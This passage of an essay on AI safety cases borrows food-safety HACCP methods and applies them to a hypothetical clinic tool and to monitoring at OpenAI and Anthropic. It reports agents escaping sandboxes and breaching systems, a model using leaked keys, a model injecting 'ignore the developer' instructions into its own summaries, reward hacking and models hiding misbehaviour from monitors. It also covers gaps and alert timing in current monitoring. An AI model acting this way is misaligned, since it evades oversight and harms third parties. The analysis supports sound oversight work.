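A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being monitored, whereas chicken reaches the same temperature whether or not anyone measures it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may understand their testing and monitoring better than researchers believe. If so, researchers have less reason to be confident that models cannot exploit gaps in the monitoring.

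The big advantage of a model that reads conversations is that it can notice problems nobody listed. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using models to look for signs in users' reactions that an answer let them down, even when the users haven't realised it. At the clinic, a dose check wouldn't flag a patient's message asking why the new tablets are a different colour, but a careful reader would respond to it.

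### How many hazardous events come before the first detection

Thorough review of every conversation is expensive, so a developer may review only a sample. Suppose, for illustration, that one interaction in 100,000 is hazardous, that reviewers read 1% of interactions at random, and that they recognise 90% of the hazardous ones they read. The chance that a given interaction is hazardous, falls into the sample and gets recognised is

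0.00001 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.00000009

or nine in 100 million. The first detection therefore comes, on average, after about 11 million interactions, of which about 111 are hazardous. Reviewers will have missed about 110 before they catch one.

The figure of 111 does not depend on how rare the hazard is. If reviewers read a share *r* of interactions and recognise a share *d* of the hazardous ones they read, the average number of hazardous events up to and including the first detection is 1/(*rd*). A rarer hazard takes longer to detect, but on average just as many people encounter it before it is detected.

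The wait can be much longer by chance. One time in 20, the first detection will come after more than 33 million interactions, including about 330 hazardous events. A developer who has seen no detections in 33 million interactions can therefore be 95% confident only that the hazard rate is below one in 100,000.

The clinic could not monitor such a hazard alone, because at 50,000 replies a year it would wait an average of 222 years for its first detection. A developer whose model serves thousands of clinics could find the hazard within weeks if the clinics allowed it to check their replies.

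Reading more interactions helps much more than recognising hazardous ones more reliably. If reviewers read 10% of interactions instead of 1%, the average number of hazardous events up to the first detection falls from 111 to 11. If they instead learn to recognise 99% of the hazardous interactions they read, up from 90%, it falls only to 101. Choosing which interactions to read helps most. Suppose a screening program flags 1% of the traffic and this 1% contains 80% of the hazardous interactions. Reviewers who read only the flagged interactions read as much as before, but the first detection comes after an average of 1/(0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.4, hazardous events.

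Targeted review can miss a new kind of hazard altogether if the screen never flags it. OpenAI therefore also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag. If that layer recognised 90% of hazardous cases, it would first detect a new kind of hazard after about 22 events on average. NDTV Profit reports that the most advanced training runs and all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer.

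Finding a hazard before it reaches users is better still. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method in which an unreleased model writes the next response in real, anonymised conversations that people had with an older model. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations, enough to produce about 13 examples of a one-in-100,000 hazard without exposing any user to them. When a problem's frequency changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. The method works less well for uses that people had not yet tried with the older model, and predicting the direction of a change is easier than predicting a rate.

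### How quickly OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm

In July 2026, agents running on an internal OpenAI model got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour for those evaluations. It later expanded its monitoring and ran the recorded activity through the new system. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first got out, and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes such an alert "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

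That is plausible, since 30 hours is a long time. But OpenAI ran the replay itself, using the incident that had led it to strengthen its monitoring. The replay is good evidence that the monitors would catch the same thing again, but weaker evidence that they would catch the next incident, which may look different.

A live case in September is more convincing, because nobody picked it in advance to make the system look good. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This is still only one case, and any escape that the monitors missed could not have been reported with it.

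Both times cover only the wait for an alert, and somebody still has to respond to it. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from running alerts around the clock for all its work. Only alerts from the most advanced training can wake someone at night. Alerts about other traffic are limited to working hours, and alerts about internal Codex traffic are off. If working hours end at six on Friday evening and begin at nine on Monday morning, an alert could wait 63 hours, about twice the margin in the replay. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would largely solve this problem.

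METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in July and August trying to defeat the monitoring that OpenAI used before the expansion. They found that about a tenth of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed, and that review of a long task could come very late. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses. It now checks its most advanced training and its Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work, and is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

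### Incidents that took weeks or months to find

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, writes that the model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

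The tip did no known harm, because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. That was lucky, but it shouldn't count in favour of Anthropic's own safeguards, because the spam filter belonged to somebody else and the next website might not have one.

The incident also shows how monitoring depends on the hazard analysis. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had forbidden the model to take several risky steps, such as buying things or opening accounts, but that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that checked only for breaches of those rules could easily have let the tip through.

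Other detection times fall between OpenAI's 15 minutes and Anthropic's 72 days. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, covers six disclosures that OpenAI made in September. In one, an internal model wrote instructions unrelated to its task into its own working summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found this 22 days after it happened on July 18. In another, a model used access keys that other people had left exposed online, and OpenAI found out after ten days.

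Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident that took about seven months to find. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations, and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

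Finding all four again is only mildly reassuring, because a search that detected just 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic could test its search more rigorously by planting a few hundred invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds, as the clinic does with its sorter.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this was the best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples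 that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not attack the monitoring system themselves, although METR had done so at OpenAI. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. For a safety case, METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much damage, the claim depends little on monitoring now but would depend on it much more once the models improve.

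### How training can spoil a signal

Many monitors rely on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This works well when the model writes down what it is doing, for example that it is about to cheat, but less well when it cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

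Training can destroy this advantage. If a model earns less reward when its written reasoning reveals misbehaviour, it may learn to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. OpenAI observed this effect in earlier research, according to Diario TI. Suppose a model takes 1,000 shortcuts during training and mentions 900 of them in its reasoning. The developer then penalises every shortcut the model mentions, and later the model takes 600 shortcuts and mentions 400. The number of unmentioned shortcuts has doubled from 100 to 200, although the fall in alarms from 900 to 400 would look like a success on its own. A monitor that relies on the written reasoning now misses one shortcut in three, up from one in ten.

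This can happen without any intention to deceive. Training strengthens whatever earns a higher score. If the penalty depends on what the model writes, the model can avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by leaving them out of its written reasoning, and training will strengthen both. Similarly, if a food plant paid oven staff a bonus for every week without a low temperature in the log, some would watch the oven more closely, but others would stop recording low readings.

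For this reason, when a training example sets off OpenAI's monitors, the company does not change the reward or remove the example. As a result, a model may keep a reward it earned by misbehaving. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused higher-risk training for several weeks and built a classifier, modified to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

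Developers can reduce the drawback by repairing the training tasks so that misbehaviour is no longer rewarded, without changing the monitoring. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and reviewed them, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*, a Japanese news report. It found problems such as exploitable rewards, corrupted tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

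Monitoring can still become less reliable when flags influence training decisions. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks its monitors' flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. If a developer kept restarting training until the flags stopped, it could end up choosing a model whose problems its monitors miss. To help catch this, the developer could keep a separate monitor that plays no part in training decisions and compare its flags with those of the monitors that do.

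### Reviewers' time and patients' privacy

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows why people can't do most of this work. A first scan for signs of internet access reduced the total to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At two minutes per transcript, one person would have needed about 307,000 hours, or roughly 170 years of full-time work. Because Claude may share the blind spots of the Claude models it reviews, it would be worth having people, or another company's model, read a few hundred of the same transcripts.

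False alarms take up the remaining staff's time, as the arithmetic of rare hazards in the previous section suggests, and teach them to ignore alerts. Clinic staff who have dismissed 50 wrong alerts this week will probably look at the next one less carefully, so a monitor that raises more alerts can prevent less harm.

Privacy limits what anyone may read. The clinic's second listed loss is that a patient's private information gets out, and each extra copy or reader of a conversation makes that more likely. The clinic can reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy by limiting what each reviewer sees. A pharmacist checking doses needs the draft and the medication list, but not the patient's name or address. Removing names is less helpful for hazards that involve identity, such as sending a reply to the wrong patient.

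Some customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of their data. Diario TI notes that the version of the monitoring that covers outside customers honours these agreements, which can limit the context it has. It doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's own reviewers, but it can pause a conversation, and business customers can receive automatic alerts. A clinic that relied on this arrangement would therefore have to name someone to receive the alerts and give that person time to read them.

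### Corrective action after the answer has gone out

When the chicken plant found a reading of 161 °F, it could hold back everything it had cooked since the last good reading. But an AI answer often reaches its reader within seconds, and nobody can take it back once it has been read. The table compares five actions the clinic could take against wrong doses.

| Action | What it can still prevent | What it leaves |
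|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The patient receiving the wrong dose | Correct replies that the software blocks by mistake |
| Delayed release | The same, if a slower check finishes before the reply goes out | Errors the check misses, and harm from the wait itself |
| Human takeover | Further errors by the model | Replies already sent, and a growing queue |
| Rollback | Further errors that came with a new version | Replies already sent, and errors the old version also makes |
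| Notification | Further harm from advice the patient has already read | Harm that has already happened |

A safeguard has to block an action before it takes effect. Since its incidents, Anthropic has used a classifier that detects attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and notifies a person. When a safeguard blocks an action, however, the developer learns less about what the model would have done next.

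Delaying the release of replies is the closest equivalent to holding a batch of chicken. The clinic could hold every routine reply for 15 minutes while a slower program compares it with the full record. Few patients would notice the delay in a reply about a repeat prescription, but the same delay would be dangerous for a patient with chest pain. It would also make a live conversation almost useless, so developers of chat assistants can rarely use this method.

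Staff can take over from the tool only if enough of them are free. The clinic sends about 200 replies each working day. If a clinician needs five minutes to write one without the tool, the day's replies take nearly 17 hours, which would occupy more than two clinicians full time. Without spare staff, switching off the tool to prevent wrong doses would leave other messages unread for longer, including urgent ones that the sorter had missed.

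Stopping an agent that works for hours can prevent a lot of harm. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November for its research work. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission to continue. Once a person or a monitor orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. That would have been quick enough for an incident that unfolded over more than 30 hours, but it would be too slow for a dangerous answer that a user can read in ten seconds.

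Control Room also "fails closed", meaning it denies every request if the service itself breaks down. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the opposite arrangement. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both Anthropic's classifiers and the logging on traffic from contractors who gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A lack of alerts during those months was not evidence of safety, because the system could not have raised any. A monitoring plan should therefore treat a missing measurement as a passed limit.

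What should happen when part of the system breaks depends on the hazard. If the clinic's dose check breaks, the software should hold every draft that mentions a dose. If the message sorter breaks, staff should treat every message as urgent until someone repairs the sorter, because refusing messages would be the worst response.

Developers can also roll back training. After Anthropic saw signs in February 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was exploiting flaws in its rewards, the company discarded three days of training. This was easier than recalling a product because no customer had used the result.

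Notification is the only action in the table that can help people who already have a bad answer, and it depends on good records. Suppose the clinic tests its dose check every Monday and finds that it has stopped working. About 1,000 replies have gone out since the last good test, and the clinic has to find the ones that mention a dose, compare each with the record, and telephone the patients whose doses were wrong. With a daily test, it would have to search only about 200. Calling early matters because a patient who has taken the wrong tablets for two days can still avoid taking them on the third.

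Calling the reader does not help if they wanted the dangerous answer. If a developer discovers that it has given someone real help towards a weapon, it can close the account and warn the authorities, but it can't take back what the person has learned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats from internal use of its models, and it lists monitoring after the fact separately from measures that block an action. Other developers should do the same. Monitoring after the fact can support a claim that an error will not continue for long, but if a single event would be catastrophic, the safety case has to rely on controls that act before the event.

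Someone also has to decide when to switch the system back on. The Tribune reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days in September and resumed on October 1. The clinic should set its conditions for restarting in advance, when the manager is not under pressure from a queue. It could require that someone has found the cause, that the repaired dose check has stopped a new set of made-up wrong doses, and that a clinician not involved in the repair has reviewed the results.

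## How hazards, control points and limits fit together in a safety case

The clinic now has a list of hazards, control points with limits, a monitoring schedule and plans for when something goes wrong. To turn these into a safety case, it has to show how they combine to make the drafting tool safe enough to use.

### The argument in six premises

The clinic wants to conclude that the tool's risk to patients is acceptable. Nobody appears to have published the argument in exactly this form, but it follows the HACCP principles:

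1. The clinic has found every significant hazard.
2. It can control each of those hazards at one or more points.
3. While every control point stays within its limit, the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. If a control point goes outside its limit, monitoring reveals this in time to act.
5. Corrective action then keeps the harm to an acceptable level.
6. The model, the clinic and the way people use the tool are still the ones the clinic analysed.

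The remaining risk is acceptable when every control point is within its limit. If one is not, monitoring reveals it and corrective action contains the harm. The risk is therefore acceptable in both cases, as long as the clinic hasn't overlooked a hazard and its analysis still describes the system in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which sorts the claims in AI safety cases into types, has a category for claims like this, in which safety holds only under stated constraints.

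If any premise is false, the safety case no longer supports its conclusion, though the patients might still be safe through luck or a safeguard the case did not include.

Suppose nobody at the clinic had thought of the patient who mentions chest pain in a prescription request. That patient could die even though every control worked and the logs showed no problems. To show that it searched properly for hazards, the clinic needs a record of who searched, which methods they used and how far their separate lists agreed, along with reports of near misses since then.

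A listed hazard can also lack a control that works in time, as when a message about chest pain waits two days for a clinician. The clinic therefore has to identify the step that controls each hazard and show that it acts before the harm occurs.

Staff can keep within a limit that is too loose, as the plants did when they cooked poultry using the table for beef. Validation, such as a trial on the clinic's own messages, is needed to check whether the limit is tight enough.

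Monitoring and corrective action need rehearsals. The manager could put the sorter's test messages in the wrong queue one morning and time how long someone takes to notice. She could then ask staff to find every patient who received advice about a dose in the past week. This might show that the software keeps the model's drafts but not the replies that clinicians edited and sent.

Supporting the last premise requires a record of the model's version, standing instructions and permitted uses, and someone to check that these still match the analysis. A model update or a new use can suddenly make the premise false while every reading stays within its limit.

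If a reader is 95% sure of each of the six premises and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all six are true is 0.95^6, or about 74%. Depending on how the doubts overlap, the chance could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. To be 95% sure of all six when the doubts are unrelated, the reader would have to be about 99.1% sure of each. The clinic should therefore work hardest on its weakest premise, even if another one would be easier to improve.

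### The clinic's plan in full

All the figures in this plan are illustrative. Suppose the clinic will tolerate one patient a year waiting too long for urgent help, and requires the message sorter to catch 95% of urgent messages. These limits are inconsistent because the clinic receives 250 urgent messages a year, and a sorter that caught exactly 95% would miss 12 or 13 of them. To miss only one, it would have to catch 99.6%, and a single miss among the clinic's 200 weekly test messages would put it below that limit.

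The clinic could instead reduce the number of urgent messages it receives. Before patients can write, its website could ask whether they have chest pain, trouble breathing or certain other symptoms, and tell those who do to call an ambulance. If four in five patients with urgent symptoms called one instead of writing, 50 urgent messages a year would remain, and a sorter that caught 98% of them would miss one. But the people who still write are probably those whose symptoms are hardest to recognise, like the patient with "an elephant on my ribs", so the clinic has to measure the 98% on messages like theirs.

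With this limit, staff act on the fifth miss among a week's 200 test messages. A sorter with a true detection rate of 99.2% would set off a false alarm about once a year. If the rate fell to 95%, the test would set off an alarm within a week about 97% of the time.

The table gives the plan for three hazards. Planted errors are made-up drafts that the software deletes if anyone approves them.

| | Wrong dose | Missed emergency | Another patient's data |
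|---|---|---|---|
| Critical control points | Software compares each dose with the record, then a clinician reviews the draft | The website's questions, then the software that sorts messages | The model has permission to open only the sender's record |
| Critical limit | The software stops every planted error, and clinicians stop at least 90% | The sorter catches 98% of test messages, and staff open flagged messages within 30 minutes | The model opens no other record |
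| Monitoring | 20 planted errors for the software each morning, and ten a month for each clinician | 40 test messages each working day, and an alert when a flagged message has waited 20 minutes | Software compares every record the model opens with the sender's identity |
| Corrective action | Hold all drafts that mention a dose, check replies sent since the last good test, and call affected patients | Read every waiting message at once, and all new ones until the sorter works | Cut off the model's access to records, hold its drafts, and tell the patients concerned |
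| Evidence | A trial on past messages, results for planted errors, and a pharmacist's check of sent replies | A trial on real messages that clinicians have labelled, and timed drills | Attempts by testers to open other records, and the access log |

The privacy column is the strongest because ordinary software can enforce the rule exactly. But the rule covers only what the model can open, so a receptionist could still attach a reply to the wrong patient's account, with or without AI.

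A less obvious weakness of the dose column is that wrong doses can reach patients while every reading is within its limit. Suppose the model drafts 50 wrong doses a year. In 48 cases, the dose differs from the record, so the software stops the draft. In the other two, the record is out of date after a hospital stay, so the software and the clinician both approve the draft, and the wrong dose reaches the patient.

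More frequent tests would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the old records. If the software broke twice a year and the clinic took a week to notice each time, about two wrong drafts a year would reach the clinicians, who would stop 90% of them. The breakdowns would therefore add about one wrong dose every five years.

Feakins and colleagues describe a principle from British safety regulation for judging whether a risk is acceptable. Operators must make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop when the cost of further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The clinic could ask patients who write about their medicines whether they have been in hospital in the past month, and have a pharmacist call the hospital about those who have. At ten minutes each, 500 such calls a year would take about 83 hours. That is a modest amount of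 time for preventing most of two dangerous errors, so under this principle the clinic should add the check.

In England, two NHS standards already require much of this paperwork. DCB0129 applies to organisations that make health software and DCB0160 to organisations that deploy it. The 2018 versions of both require a clinical safety case report, a hazard log and a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered clinician. A hazard log is a running list of hazards, with the causes, controls and estimated risk of each. Feakins and colleagues add that an organisation can link its log to a tracking system that assigns someone to reduce each unacceptable risk. The clinic's table would fit into such a log and add the readings at which staff have to act.

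Separate standards for makers and deployers suit AI well, because a software company can't know that this clinic leaves some messages for two days. But the maker of the drafting tool may have bought the model from a developer of general-purpose AI, and may know little about how that developer trained it.

### Arguments that rely on the model instead of its controls

HACCP assumes that a significant hazard needs a control. An AI developer might instead argue that its model is incapable of causing the harm, or that it could cause the harm but won't. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, an early and influential proposal for AI, distinguished four kinds of argument:

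- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** it could not do so given the measures around it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it consistently behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge it to be safe.

The clinic's plan is mostly a control argument. For example, the clinic limits which records the model can open so that it doesn't have to rely on the model to keep their contents confidential.

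To argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, a developer has a red team work out how the model, or people using it, could cause one. The team then designs simpler tasks that any model able to carry out those strategies could also do, and the developer trains the model to do them. If the model still fails, it probably can't carry out the strategies either. The argument also requires the red team to be about as good at finding strategies as the people who will later use the model. This is difficult to show, and a hazard list has the same weakness.

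Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability and then, as models became more powerful, on control, trustworthiness and finally deference. This has partly happened. OpenAI can no longer argue that its best models cannot find and exploit unknown security flaws, so it depends on safeguards. However, when METR agreed in July 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, it still relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities.

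The 2024 framework has six steps, modelled on methods such as FMEA. The developer describes the system and where it will operate, lists unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody can steal the model. It then divides the system into parts, assesses what each part could do alone, and then assesses what they could do together. These steps cover the hazards and operating conditions well, but they do not include a measured limit for each control or a corrective action for when the control fails, both of which HACCP could supply.

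Clymer and colleagues apply a limit to the final estimate, such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a fixed period of use. The developer needs a new assessment when that period ends. This expiry date is a good idea because it forces a review even if nobody has noticed a change. But even a risk as small as 0.1% adds up across releases. If ten developers each released four models a year, and each release carried an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4% a year. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower limits for worse outcomes, but a regulator would also have to consider how many safety cases it was going to approve.

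They also rated 16 example arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three, and monitoring was among the highest rated.

### Who bears the remaining risk

A plan can meet its limits and still treat some patients badly. Suppose one in ten of the clinic's test messages imitates patients who write in a second language, and the sorter catches only 80% of these but all of the others. It then misses four of the week's 200 test messages, so it catches exactly 98%, which is within the limit. If real messages followed the same pattern, the one patient a year whose delay the clinic tolerates would always come from this group.

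*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from safety researchers at the University of York, puts this problem at the top of the safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top-level argument is ethical and includes the claim that benefits and remaining risks are shared fairly among everyone affected. Lower-level arguments cover the whole system in its setting and the AI models inside it, with separate versions for single-purpose and general-purpose models. At the clinic, the simplest way to meet the fairness claim would be to set the sorter's limit for each group of patients as well as overall.

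The argument about the whole system resembles HACCP in deriving measurable requirements from identified hazards. For example, a satellite that uses AI to detect wildfires must locate a fire to within 200 metres, alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting, and identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures in the area. It may raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month.

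These requirements could serve as critical limits, but the 95% requirement would be hard to monitor, because a satellite doesn't record the fires it misses. Its operator would have to compare the alerts with fires reported by people on the ground. The limit on false alarms is easy to justify if the existing service is good enough, but somebody should check that it is.

The BIG argument improves on the six premises in two ways. First, Habli and colleagues require a system to stay sufficiently safe outside its intended conditions, whereas the clinic's argument assumes that people use the tool only as the clinic expected. For instance, the clinic's software could pass a message in an untested language to staff without a draft. Second, they attach a separate "confidence argument" to important steps. For the hazard list, this explains how people generated, reviewed and updated it, so that readers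 can judge whether to believe it is complete.

They also warn about controls that fit the official procedure but not the work. In intensive care, nurses are supposed to have a written prescription before they give a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may ask them to give the drug first and write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first could delay treatment. The clinic's dose check could cause similar trouble when a clinician has deliberately changed a dose but hasn't yet updated the record. The clinic should let clinicians override the check, ask for a reason and count the overrides, since a rising number might mean the records are getting worse.

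### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case written just before release would have been too late to cover an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, while no customer was using the model. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI systems complex in ways that are hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

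Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, that the documentation has to cover training, isolation of the model and live monitoring. OpenAI also wants a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Such a plan addresses the premise that the system is still the one the company analysed.

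Other parts of the guidelines have counterparts in HACCP. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines tell developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, set thresholds that block further progress, and store records of agents' actions that nobody can edit. A blocking threshold works like a critical limit, but nobody can yet calculate how much more dangerous a model is if it recognises 5% of its tests instead of 1%.

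These guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI described safety reviews for the rest of a model's life. A model needs one review before employees can use it outside research and another before outsiders can use it. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined safeguards are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training, OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring, and it runs frontier training without live internet access. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the safety case moves from control towards trustworthiness.

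In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the September proposal would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, though he did not know whether it would be enough. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, so they are better evidence of its intentions than of its practice.

### Arguing for a decision already made

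People who write a safety case usually work for an organisation that wants to use the system, so they may collect favourable evidence until they have enough to fill the document. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan although it had a safety case. Habli and colleagues cite the official review of the accident as a warning that safety cases can turn into paperwork that does little for safety.

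Selective evidence can make a poor safeguard look reliable. If a safeguard passes each test only half the time and the developer runs 20 tests, there is a 99% chance that it passes at least five. Five successful tests in a safety case are therefore weak evidence unless the reader also knows how many tests the developer ran. The developer can solve this particular problem by listing the tests in advance and reporting every result.

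The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence throughout development. This only partly answers him. A biased author can gather one-sided evidence for years, so someone also has to look for evidence that the conclusion is wrong.

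For each premise, the clinic can ask what it would expect to find if the premise were false, and then look for it. For example, it could ask the local hospital which of the clinic's patients had arrived as emergencies, then check whether any had written to the clinic in the previous three days. The clinic would learn more from finding one patient whose message was still in the slow queue than from another month of successful tests.

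Clymer and colleagues suggested a more formal version in which reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That is a reason to be careful with the term, but a risk case could still be useful as a check on a safety case, even if it fails as a replacement for one.

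OpenAI's guidelines include a similar process. Bu reports that after a team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The veto is valuable because the other leaders can't outvote a single doubter. The dissent report gives the leaders a second source, since they may all overlook the same flaw if they read only the safety case.

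A dissent report works only if employees feel free to disagree. OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni tell the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their letter gives one side of a disputed event. But if employees believe they could lose their jobs for dissenting, a dissent report with no serious objections is weak evidence that employees have none.

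Outside reviewers have less to fear from a company's managers. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers.

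Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not provoke it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use depends heavily on the one about detection. If a model made ten attempts and monitors had a 30% chance of catching each one, there would be only a 3% chance that they missed all ten. If they had a 5% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all ten would be 60%, and a clean record would be very weak evidence that no attempts had occurred. Apollo should therefore establish how well the monitors work before it draws conclusions from what they found.

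Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These are better terms than METR and Redwood Research had when they tested OpenAI's monitoring over the summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary, and that the reviewers had not verified OpenAI's fixes. Mowshowitz still considers the new access much weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

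### Borrowing the name without the practice

AI researchers often justify safety cases on the grounds that other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification holds only if AI developers also adopt the engineering methods behind those industries' safety cases. A developer that tests a finished model and calls the write-up a safety case gains credibility from the comparison with nuclear engineering while using few of its methods.

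Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence of their effectiveness as a form of regulation. Industries have adopted them mostly because the idea seems sound. Britain introduced them after the Windscale nuclear site fire in 1957 and extended them after other disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion in 1988 and the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017, which killed 72 people. These accidents prompted many other reforms at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of safety cases.

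A developer can answer both points by defending each practice on its own merits. The clinic has good reason to test its message sorter every day, whether or not safety cases prevented accidents on oil platforms. If it removed the words "safety case" from the plan, the limits, drills and records would protect patients just as well. The written argument has the narrower purpose of helping people notice gaps, such as the contradiction between a 95% limit and one missed emergency a year.

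OpenAI's move to safety cases before training brings it closer to the continuous process that Feakins and colleagues want. They also object to splitting a system's safety case into separate components, such as one for early training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's staged reviews could have this problem. For example, if training rewards a model for hiding its reasoning, monitoring its later use becomes less reliable. The team that reviews a release should therefore read the safety case for training, any dissent report and the replies to it.

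### When tests do not predict use

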